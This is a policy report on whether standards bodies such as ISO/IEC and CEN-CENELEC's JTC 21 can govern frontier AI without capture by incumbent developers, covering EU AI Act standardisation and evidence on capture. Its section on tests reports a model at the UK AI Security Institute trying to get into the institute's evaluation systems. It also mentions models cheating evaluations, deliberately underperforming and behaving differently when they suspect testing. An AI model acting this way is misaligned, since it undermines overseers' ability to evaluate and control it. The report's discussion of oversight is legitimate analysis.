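# Can technical standards bodies govern frontier AI without being captured by incumbents?

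## How standards bodies work and how a voluntary standard gains force

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers, the symbols on a car's dashboard and the radio signals a laptop uses to find a Wi-Fi network. Standards bodies, the organizations that write them, are mostly private. Companies and other members send engineers and specialists to committees that work out the text together. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a contract or market pressure forces them to.

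Governments have long relied on standards bodies to fill in the detail of safety law, and the European Union now does the same for artificial intelligence. The AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies to work out what those duties mean in engineering practice. This arrangement is awkward for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because only a few companies can build such models and those companies hold much of the knowledge a standard would need.

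### Four kinds of standard

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. The Internet Protocol, for example, lets computers on separate networks exchange data. In AI, an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity publishes a common format for attaching a record of origin to an image or video, so that one company's software can read a record written by another's.

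A measurement standard specifies how to test or count something, but not what score is good enough. Under one telephone standard, listeners rate the speech quality of a call from one to five. ISO/IEC 5259-2 similarly defines measures of data quality for machine learning.

Performance standards go further and set a measurable result that a product must reach. Mobile-phone standards cap the power a handset may leak into neighbouring radio channels, and the US agency NIST caps how often a biometric login, such as face recognition, may accept the wrong person.

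A process standard sets requirements for how a company manages something, rather than for its products. Many telecom operators follow ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. Its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to evaluate risks, document its data and run controls that an independent auditor can check. The auditor's certificate covers the management system and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

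Most AI standards written for the EU will probably focus more on process than on measurable results. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains why with an example from food safety. Experts can set a limit on lead in food, and non-experts can then apply it to laboratory results. AI products are too varied for that, and nobody has decades of experience with them, so the standards will likely require expert judgement each time someone applies them. The Commission's request for AI standards shows the same tendency. Its preamble describes harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) as "performance-based", but its annex accepts specifications that are "process-based or methodology-based".

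### Who writes standards

ISO and IEC are the two largest standards bodies. By one estimate, they produced about 85% of international product standards as of 2010 (United States Studies Centre, *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, 2024). Countries take part through national committees, which send experts to the working groups that write the standards. For each technical committee, one country's standards body runs the secretariat. ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, produced ISO/IEC 42001.

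Other bodies admit companies directly, and one has no membership at all.

| Kind | Body | Who may join | Who votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International | ISO (International Organization for Standardization), IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) | One national body per country | National bodies |
| International, part of the UN | ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | Governments; companies and universities as paying members of a sector | Governments hold the formal vote |
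| European | CEN and CENELEC (European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards) | National bodies | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries |
| European | ETSI (European Telecommunications Standards Institute) | Companies, agencies, universities | Members; national bodies alone on standards that the Commission requests |
| National | DIN (Germany), ANSI (United States) and others | Companies, agencies and groups in the country, usually for a fee | Committee members, who also settle the country's vote abroad |
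| Consortium | W3C (World Wide Web Consortium) | Organizations, for a fee | Members, if consensus fails |
| Consortium | 3GPP (mobile networks) | Companies that belong to a regional partner such as ETSI | Those companies, if consensus fails |
| Open community | IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) | Any individual | Nobody; chairs judge "rough consensus" |
| Government agency | NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology, United States) | No membership; anyone may comment on drafts | Nobody; the agency decides |

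A company has no vote of its own at ISO or CEN, but it can pay the expert a national body sends, and it can sit on the national committee that decides how the country votes.

### One European standard, step by step

EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems, is the first standard to have completed the full procedure under the AI Act. It is a process standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation.

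The route begins with a request from the European Commission. It sent one to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request lists ten topics for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Officials negotiate a draft of any such request with the standards bodies and other interested parties before issuing it. The bodies may refuse, but Pouget and colleagues note that they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the new one of 31 August 2025, which the Commission had set only ten weeks in advance.

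The work went to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC for AI. Specialists apply through a national standards body, whose committee can appoint them to the working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts. A code of conduct obliges them to work for the "net benefit of the European community", which may mean setting aside the wishes of whoever pays for their salary and travel. People from more than 20 countries take part, and many had never drafted a standard before, according to committee slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

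The Annex III organizations are four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. Under the rules that CEN-CENELEC (2026) presented to committee officers, they can join any working group as experts without going through a national body. In the technical committee above the working group, they are observers. They can comment on a draft at the later stages, but only the national bodies can vote.

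Experts draft the standards in working groups, under confidentiality rules that forbid them to reveal working drafts or the course of discussions. A draft advances when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered to follow JTC 21 as counsellors. They advise on what the AI Act requires and comment on drafts, but they do not write the text or vote. In November 2026, the Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

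European committees prefer to build on ISO and IEC texts, partly because world trade rules discourage regional standards that act as barriers. For quality management, however, the Commission found that the goals and definitions of the existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

Once a working group completes a draft, the draft goes out to public enquiry. Each national body collects comments in its own country, then votes and sends the comments back. In Germany, DIN (2026) published the draft of EN 18286 in February 2026, took comments until 20 April and sold copies starting at 149.80 euros. CEN (2025) reported that 31 of the 34 national bodies run an online platform for comments.

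The comments often contradict each other. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk a no vote from the country behind it in the next round. It can also delete passages that are too controversial. This gets the text approved, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

In the formal vote that traditionally follows, the national bodies accept or reject the final text, and only minor edits are possible. The emergency measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) let delayed AI standards skip this vote and go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, with the comments held over for the next version. Under the same measures, a small group of already active experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the full working groups saw them for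 final comments.

CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a plan to make direct publication the default for European standards generally from early 2027. A formal vote will follow only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. If a working group rejects every objection and changes nothing, there will be no further ballot, so national bodies cannot bargain by threatening to vote no later. They can still vote no at the enquiry, but they must do so before they know how their comments will be handled.

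CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026. They had published it by the end of July, but it had no legal effect until Commission officials compared the text with the Act and with the request. The Commission hires outside consultants to do this for some other laws, but uses its own staff for AI. About a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in a trial run in February 2025.

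The last step is citation in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, EN 18286 was cited on 14 October 2026. That was almost three and a half years after the original request, and the other requested standards were still in development. By then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. Three and a half years is still shorter than the European average of six, which the Commission wants to cut to four, as The Brussels Times reported in October in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

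### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Citation triggers the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts take a product that meets the cited standard to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities must disprove conformity. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption applies only to the requirements mapped there.

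A provider can ignore the standard and rely on its own reading of the law, with help from lawyers or handbooks, but then risks an authority reading the law differently. Following the standard will be cheaper and safer for most companies, so in practice they will treat it as the law. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

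Developers of frontier models cannot yet use this route. The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to an update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission points developers to the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives no presumption of conformity. The Act also lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, where suitable standards are missing.

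A legislature or regulator can make a standard compulsory by writing it into a rule. The US Federal Communications Commission does this with a privately written method for measuring radio noise from electronic devices. Businesses tend to like looser forms of this technique. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges governments to cite "market-driven standards" instead of devising national requirements, and to consider accepting conformity with a standard as sufficient proof of compliance. It argues that differing national rules raise costs for companies of every size. That may well be true, but it is also what one would expect companies that help write the standards to argue.

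Purchasing can have a similar effect without any new law. A government that buys only from suppliers who meet a standard binds every company that wants its business. The ICC recommends this partly because it shows small firms that never sat on the committee which approach to follow. Private customers can put the same condition into a contract, and insurers can make cover, or its price, depend on it. How well this works depends on the buyer's bargaining position. A hospital that chooses among twenty software vendors can insist on a certificate, but it has much less leverage over a frontier model developer that has two or three rivals.

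Courts can give weight to a standard after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice is relevant but not conclusive evidence of what was reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A developer that follows a weak industry standard may therefore still lose in court, though the claimant would have to show what better care looked like.

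Market pressure can also enforce a standard without any authority. A phone that does not follow the 3GPP specifications cannot join the network, so manufacturers follow them. This is the strongest force behind telecom and internet standards, but it applies only partly to AI. It works for file formats and interfaces, where an incompatible product is useless to the buyer. A model that skips a safety test runs just as well as one that passed it, and customers may never notice that the test was skipped. A safety standard for frontier AI would therefore need to gain force in one of the other ways.

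### The question

In this report, a standards body governs frontier AI only if it changes what frontier developers test before release, disclose, or refrain from building. A standard that just certifies their existing practices does not count, however many of them adopt it. The concern is that these developers may write the standard themselves. They are incumbents, companies already strong in the market the standard would govern, and a committee can hardly do without their knowledge. Capture would occur if the industry caused a lasting shift in the standard away from the public interest and towards its own.

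## What a standard for frontier AI could specify

A standards committee can only specify what its members know how to do. For frontier AI, they know enough to agree on vocabulary, the format of an incident report and the steps of a risk assessment. They know much less about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and nobody has a settled view of how much ability is too much. A rule about what a developer must not build would need both the tests and an agreed limit.

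### Vocabulary, incident reports and procedures

Standards for shared terms are the furthest along. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines the basic concepts of AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by December 2025 its drafters had secured approval, with comments, for an amendment on generative AI. Definitions need no measurement, and most of the choices are technical, but a few are not. For example, when a committee decides whether "risk" means harm to people or a threat to a company's plans, it also decides which risks later documents will address.

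Incident reports are nearly as easy on the technical side. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists an SC 42 project on the data elements such a report should contain. A common format would let a regulator compare reports from different companies. The harder choice is which events a company must report, and that is largely a value judgement. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to:

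- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Safety researchers would want to hear about some events that probably would not count as serious under the Act, such as one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. According to UK AISI, the model under test wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet, trying to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing.

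Risk management procedures are also mature. Other industries have long identified hazards, estimated the likelihood and severity of harm, reduced the risk, judged what risk remains, and monitored products after sale. JTC 21's draft, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), adapts this sequence from product safety and takes one of its definitions from the standard for medical devices. However, the estimates are only as reliable as the data behind them. A maker of infusion pumps can consult failure records from thousands of devices, but there are no comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics.

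The draft also leaves the central value judgement, which risks are acceptable, to the provider. Each provider must set objective criteria for making it, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A catalogue of AI risks might have given providers more guidance. ETUC's newsletter reports that the working group set aside early contributions to such a catalogue to finish the main text sooner, and planned to return to the subject in 2026.

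### Tests, security and thresholds

An evaluation protocol specifies which tasks to set a model, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and how to score them. Such testing is fairly well understood for narrow tasks. SC 42 and JTC 21 have drafts on evaluating language-processing and computer-vision systems, where a tester can often compare the output with a correct answer. Safety testers of frontier models have harder questions to answer, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or whether it would deceive the people supervising it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

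High scores can mislead too. AISI built a monitor to catch models that cheat in its evaluations and revised it several times to cut false alarms. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how models may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate (UK AISI, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

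Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Such a model may still behave normally in the test, but a good result is then weaker evidence of how it behaves when it believes its actions are real. If models come to solve hard problems without visible reasoning, a protocol that required auditors to search their written reasoning for signs of deception would also become less useful, even if every auditor followed it correctly.

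Publishing a test also weakens it, because developers can train models on it, deliberately or not. In a similar case, Volkswagen installed software that recognized the fixed laboratory test for diesel emissions and cut pollution only during the test. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads, which are harder to recognize. A standard for frontier models could likewise specify the testing method and keep the tasks secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the results.

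The European Commission also reviews drafts of harmonised European AI standards against a checklist that says tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Few tests for deception could meet those criteria today. Most of the choices in such a protocol are technical, but deciding which dangers to test for, and how much a company must spend looking for them, involves judgements about whose safety matters and at what cost.

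Methods for securing model weights are more mature. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies already know how to restrict access to valuable files, log who opens them and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre expects some existing controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family to carry over to AI, especially for the computers and networks it runs on.

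JTC 21's cybersecurity draft adds attacks specific to AI, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists as tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Because the draft covers high-risk systems, it would not directly govern how a developer guards the weights of an unreleased frontier model. A standard that did so could specify controls and ways to check them, but a failed break-in by hired specialists is weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do with more time. Deciding how strong an attacker a company must be able to repel means weighing cost and national interest.

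Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, are the least mature candidate. Each needs a valid test and a decision about what level to set. Even for the accuracy of ordinary high-risk systems, the JRC doubts that standards can prescribe a measure and a threshold in every case. It expects them to set criteria by which providers choose their own. Engineers can help estimate how much faster a novice could culture a dangerous pathogen with a frontier model's help, but they have no special authority to decide how much faster is tolerable.

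### Fairness as a test case

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) examines bias in computer systems, where standards bodies could draw on research going back to at least the 1990s and on discrimination law, which gives them something to check a system against. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write them, people at competing institutions and people who use them in government and companies.

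SC 42's specification on unwanted bias deals with systems that sort things into categories or predict a number. If such a system sorts job applicants, for example, engineers can rebalance the training data, adjust the training itself or correct the outputs afterwards, and then compare how many interviews each group receives. A large language model, by contrast, writes text for countless uses, so its developer has no single distribution of outcomes to check. Any bias the model learned from the internet also passes into the products that other companies build on it. Experts therefore agree less about how to deal with bias in these models, and the committee still needs consensus to publish anything.

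A second problem is that standards can involve value judgments. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a sign of possible discrimination. One interviewee pointed out that a system built to a standard with this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Standards committees settle disagreements on technical grounds, and many interviewees doubted that this works for fairness. One ISO/IEC report on bias avoided the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness.

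Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should stick to "trailing-edge" (well-established) problems and write fairly general rules about process and management. Nimbler institutions would then write the detailed technical specifications. These could be government institutes such as AISI or consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes tests for AI models. Shipping containers don't need a second set of specifications, because a standard that gives their dimensions and required strength is enough to build and test them.

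Roberts and Ziosi consider two other options. One is to let newer organizations replace the old ones, as the IETF overtook ISO on internet standards. But companies had their own reasons for wanting networks to connect, whereas a safety standard mostly protects other people, so companies have less reason to write a demanding one without outside pressure. This may also explain why, according to the interviews, OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the formal committees. The other option is to use ISO and IEC's existing fast-track procedures. They argue that these are still slower than the newer institutions, and that their lighter scrutiny raises the risk of corporate capture.

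They do not present fairness as representative of AI governance, and safety differs from it in two ways. People disagree less about the values involved in safety, which weakens the argument. Hardly anyone defends a model that helps to make nerve agents, while reasonable people argue about what fair hiring means. But safety is also harder to measure, which strengthens the argument, because a regulator can't count catastrophes that haven't happened the way it can count job interviews. On balance, their argument seems at least as strong for safety. A standards body could sensibly write the duty to test for dangerous abilities and leave the tests to an institution that can change them quickly.

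This division of labour would not remove the problem of capture, and could make it harder to see. The detailed specification would determine what a developer has to do, and Roberts and Ziosi note that the nimbler bodies work more closely with AI companies than the traditional ones do. A formal committee could have a balanced membership and an open enquiry while an association of developers wrote the detailed specification.

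### ISO/IEC 42001 and the limits of a process standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is already a standard of the general, managerial kind that Roberts and Ziosi recommend. It follows the same template as ISO's standards for quality management and information security. A company must decide which of its activities its AI management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It must assess its risks, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control listed in the standard's annex. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results.

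The Commission found a mismatch between this standard and Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The mismatch results from "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall aim.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organization's own objectives, and that effect can be positive. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm to a stranger who will never complain is therefore a risk under the Act, though it may hardly affect the company's objectives, while a lost contract is a risk only in ISO's sense. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organization manage its use of AI responsibly while pursuing its goals, whereas Article 17 of the Act is meant to ensure that the provider's products comply with the law. The JRC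 makes a similar criticism of international AI standards in general. That criticism is somewhat harsh for ISO/IEC 42001, which requires companies to consider effects on society, although they largely decide what to do about them.

According to the ETUC newsletter, JTC 21 still sent ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry in November 2025 for adoption as a European standard. A company could therefore follow a European standard on AI management without gaining the presumption of conformity.

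Suppose two developers each discover that a new model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. Both assess the risk, record it, put someone in charge of it and report it to senior management. The first developer delays the release until it has better safeguards. The second reasons that rival models offer similar help, accepts the risk, documents its reasons and releases the model. An auditor could find no fault with either developer's management system.

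The process has some value even in the second case, because the company had to look for the problem and left a written record that a regulator or court could use later. The European drafts leave less room for this kind of reasoning, since they are about harm to people and map their clauses to legal duties. But the risk management draft lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk, within rules on procedure and evidence. To distinguish the two developers reliably, a standard would have to state a result that a model must or must not reach.

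### What JTC 21 is writing

JTC 21 has no mandate to write that kind of standard for frontier models. The current request from the European Commission covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It asks for standards on these parts of the AI Act:

- Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
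- Article 17: quality management
- Article 43: conformity assessment

The request expires on 28 February 2027 and leaves out the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models.

The standards may still affect frontier developers indirectly. The JRC expects them to work for every high-risk system, including those that contain a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model will need to know about that model's training data and weaknesses, and may ask for this information in its contract. That could lead developers to disclose more. But a risk assessment for a hiring tool is unlikely to cover whether the underlying model can help design a weapon.

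According to Portail Qualité, by July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing 35, while SC 42 had published 44 and was developing 48. The table shows the main JTC 21 documents for the AI Act. The dates for drafts under enquiry come from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). National comment periods differ, so a draft may be open in one country and closed in another.

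| Subject | Document | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted to enquiry in May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under enquiry from May 2026; Lithuanian comment period ended on 14 July |
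| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development as of July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development as of July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development as of July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development as of July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development as of July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development as of July 2026 |

Plans have changed. In its December 2025 newsletter, ETUC expected a general draft on accuracy and robustness to reach enquiry the following February. Portail Qualité's July list of major projects omits that draft, whose number now belongs to the one on transparency. The cybersecurity text also needed a comprehensive rewrite after the Commission reviewed a working draft in late 2025.

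### Six years per standard

The European Commission found in an evaluation that a harmonised standard takes six years on average, including three for drafting and reaching consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) puts the average at 6.1 years, in reply to critics who had put it at eight. The last stage takes 1.2 years, of which CEN-CENELEC attribute 0.3 to their own delay in offering published standards for citation and 0.9 to the Commission. They now offer each standard as soon as they publish it, and the Commission's share fell to 0.7 years in 2026. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi.

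OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026, with many smaller releases in between. If the Commission had requested a standard in the month GPT-4 was released, it would arrive in the spring of 2029 at the average pace. The Commission's share of the citation process alone takes about eight months, which is longer than the gap between many releases.

This matters less for some subjects than for others. A requirement to log what a system does will still make sense in six years. But a committee that started writing safety tests in early 2023 would have designed them mainly for chatbots, whereas the model that tried to get into AISI's systems was writing and running its own code.

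Faster procedures would solve only part of the problem, because harmonised standards are designed to codify established practice. In its request, the Commission tells the drafters to reflect the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which it defines as what people in the field accept as good practice. JTC 21's risk management draft adds that this need not include research that is still experimental, and most tests for dangerous capabilities are.

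Defenders of standards can reply that process standards age slowly. A duty to look for new hazards before each release applies just as well to a model that nobody has built yet. Some of the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed similarly thought it might be better to certify organizations than language models, since a model can change soon after it is certified. This is a good answer to the concern about speed, but the duty still lets the company decide what result is good enough.

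Another reply is to write shorter documents and revise them often. JTC 21 has moved some way towards this. Under the emergency measures for delayed AI standards, CEN-CENELEC expect it to start on the next version immediately after publication. In the United States, NIST has tried "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with a wide group of people before the formal process begins.

In the EU, the citation process delays the legal effect of each revision. Only the edition cited in the Official Journal gives the presumption of conformity, so the Commission has to assess and cite each new edition separately. If JTC 21 revised a standard every year and citation took eight months, then for two thirds of each year companies would have to choose between an old edition that gives the presumption and a new one that does not yet. A test protocol outside the harmonised system could change within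 weeks, but following it would not give a company the presumption.

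## What counts as capture and how it could be shown

A weak standard does not prove capture. JTC 21's risk management draft lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable. Companies may have wanted this, or the drafters may have had no limit they could defend. The text would look the same in either case, so anyone who alleges capture has to show how the wording came about and what else the committee could have written.

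### Definitions of capture

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this view, established companies welcome rules that keep competitors out because they gain a lot from them. Each customer loses only a little and has hardly any reason to organize against the rules. In AI, the equivalent would be a safety standard so expensive to meet that only the largest developers could afford it.

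An industry can also gain by weakening a rule. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, covers both possibilities and sets a strict test for capture. Someone who alleges it must first give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, then show that the rule moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps the public but less than it would have without the industry's influence.

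Suppose an early draft of a standard requires developers to give outside testers thirty days with a new model before release, but the published version omits this requirement. Whether this is capture depends on why the standards body removed it.

Deleting the clause was capture if the developers brought it about and it made the public less safe. If their engineers only sat on the committee and commented on drafts, that was participation, which any committee on frontier AI needs. If they pressed other members to delete the clause, that was lobbying, which may fail, or may succeed for a good reason. For example, they might have pointed out that giving dozens of testers an unreleased model makes theft of its weights more likely, and the testers might have agreed. The deletion would then have served both the companies and the public. If an editor lost the clause while merging two drafts, that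 was incompetence, even if the developers welcomed it.

### Evidence from interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more simply than Carpenter and Moss do, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, regardless of intent. They also warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture because the accusation serves their own interests.

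In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Most worked in the United States, in Congress, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

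Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak or missing. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one thought that talk of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer said large companies might want a rule that codifies what they already do. Such a rule would cost them little, but their competitors would have to catch up. Standards are particularly prone to this because committees often start from existing practice.

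The experts named these channels most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems, measures and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies and trade associations make their case to policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
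| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to people they regard as experts or admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |

Some of this applies directly to standards. One expert said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Another suggested some companies may be deliberately delaying AI standards bodies. In a longer preprint, Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that joins a standards committee and repeatedly stalls the discussion.

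Interviews can uncover private meetings and informal pressure that leave no public record. But an expert's impression that companies set the agenda does not show that any rule changed as a result. The table of channels may have prompted some of the answers, and the large developers had no chance to give their side. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which outcomes go against the public interest. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it had.

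### Evidence from news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at press coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hype, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection of articles that experts had selected for their coverage of regulation and capture.

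The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The labels were also hard to apply consistently. When two researchers read each article separately, they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

Some of the mechanisms are broader than capture in the sense used here. One of the most common was disregard for existing laws, but a company can break copyright law without changing it. Another is a government adopting the industry's framing, which officials may do because the industry is right.

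Two of the 27 mechanisms concern standards. In one, companies write standards in a consortium without other affected groups. In the other, a dominant company imposes its own practices on the market. Neither was among the ten most common mechanisms, but this is weak evidence of how often they occur, because news agencies seldom cover committee drafts and JTC 21's working drafts are confidential.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation, so their list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for. Proving that a company changed a particular standard would require the committee's own records: successive drafts, the attributed comments on each draft, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment.

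### The case for private standards

A proven case of capture would not show that governments should avoid standards bodies, because companies can capture regulators too. Mueller and Yoo (2025) base their defence of private standards on this point in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unachievable ideal. They compare voluntary standards with conventional regulation as it works in practice and think standards are better in four respects.

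The first is "governance architecture". A flawed regulation binds everyone until the regulator amends it, whereas companies can abandon a flawed standard for a better one. Makers of medical AI can write their own standard if the general one does not suit them. Standards bodies also compete for participants, which gives them a reason to stay responsive.

One worry is that companies will choose the laxest standard. Mueller and Yoo reply that governments can threaten to regulate and that negligence and discrimination law already apply to AI. They also expect a public backlash against any company that chooses a weak standard written by industry over a strict one written with civil society groups.

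Companies also have more expertise than public agencies. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which agencies cannot match, and a few generalists could not cover every use of AI anyway. Developers see failures firsthand and can test whether a safeguard works in practice.

Mueller and Yoo's third argument is that standards bodies can adapt faster than regulators. Rulemaking can take years, and regulators often learn about new developments late. The first draft of the EU AI Act assumed that each system would serve a particular purpose, and lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. Standards bodies face fewer legal hurdles, and some of their members build the technology. Mueller and Yoo concede that a body that moves too early may standardize methods that do not work, and that shortcuts can shut out groups with few resources.

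Finally, a company can follow the same standard everywhere, while a country's law generally applies only within that country. An international agreement to harmonize national laws might work even better, but talks on privacy and data flows have repeatedly stalled, and Mueller and Yoo expect talks on AI to be no easier. They acknowledge that rival governments also try to influence private standards bodies.

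Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that companies can raise smaller rivals' costs through the design of a standard, and that less technical participants may not notice. Large companies can also pay specialists to follow every proposal, which most civil society groups cannot afford. But the same companies also have an advantage in dealing with regulators. In one study they cite, industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. Mueller and Yoo add that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build applications on other people's models have different interests and may keep each other in check.

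Mueller and Yoo would manage the remaining risk through the design of the standards body, with more transparency, rules on conflicts of interest and support for participants with fewer resources. They also suggest requiring consensus within each group of members. Without that rule, a committee in which civil society groups make up 15% of members can in principle declare consensus even though most of those groups object. By these criteria, they find ISO and IEC badly lacking, partly because independent experts have no formal way to take part directly.

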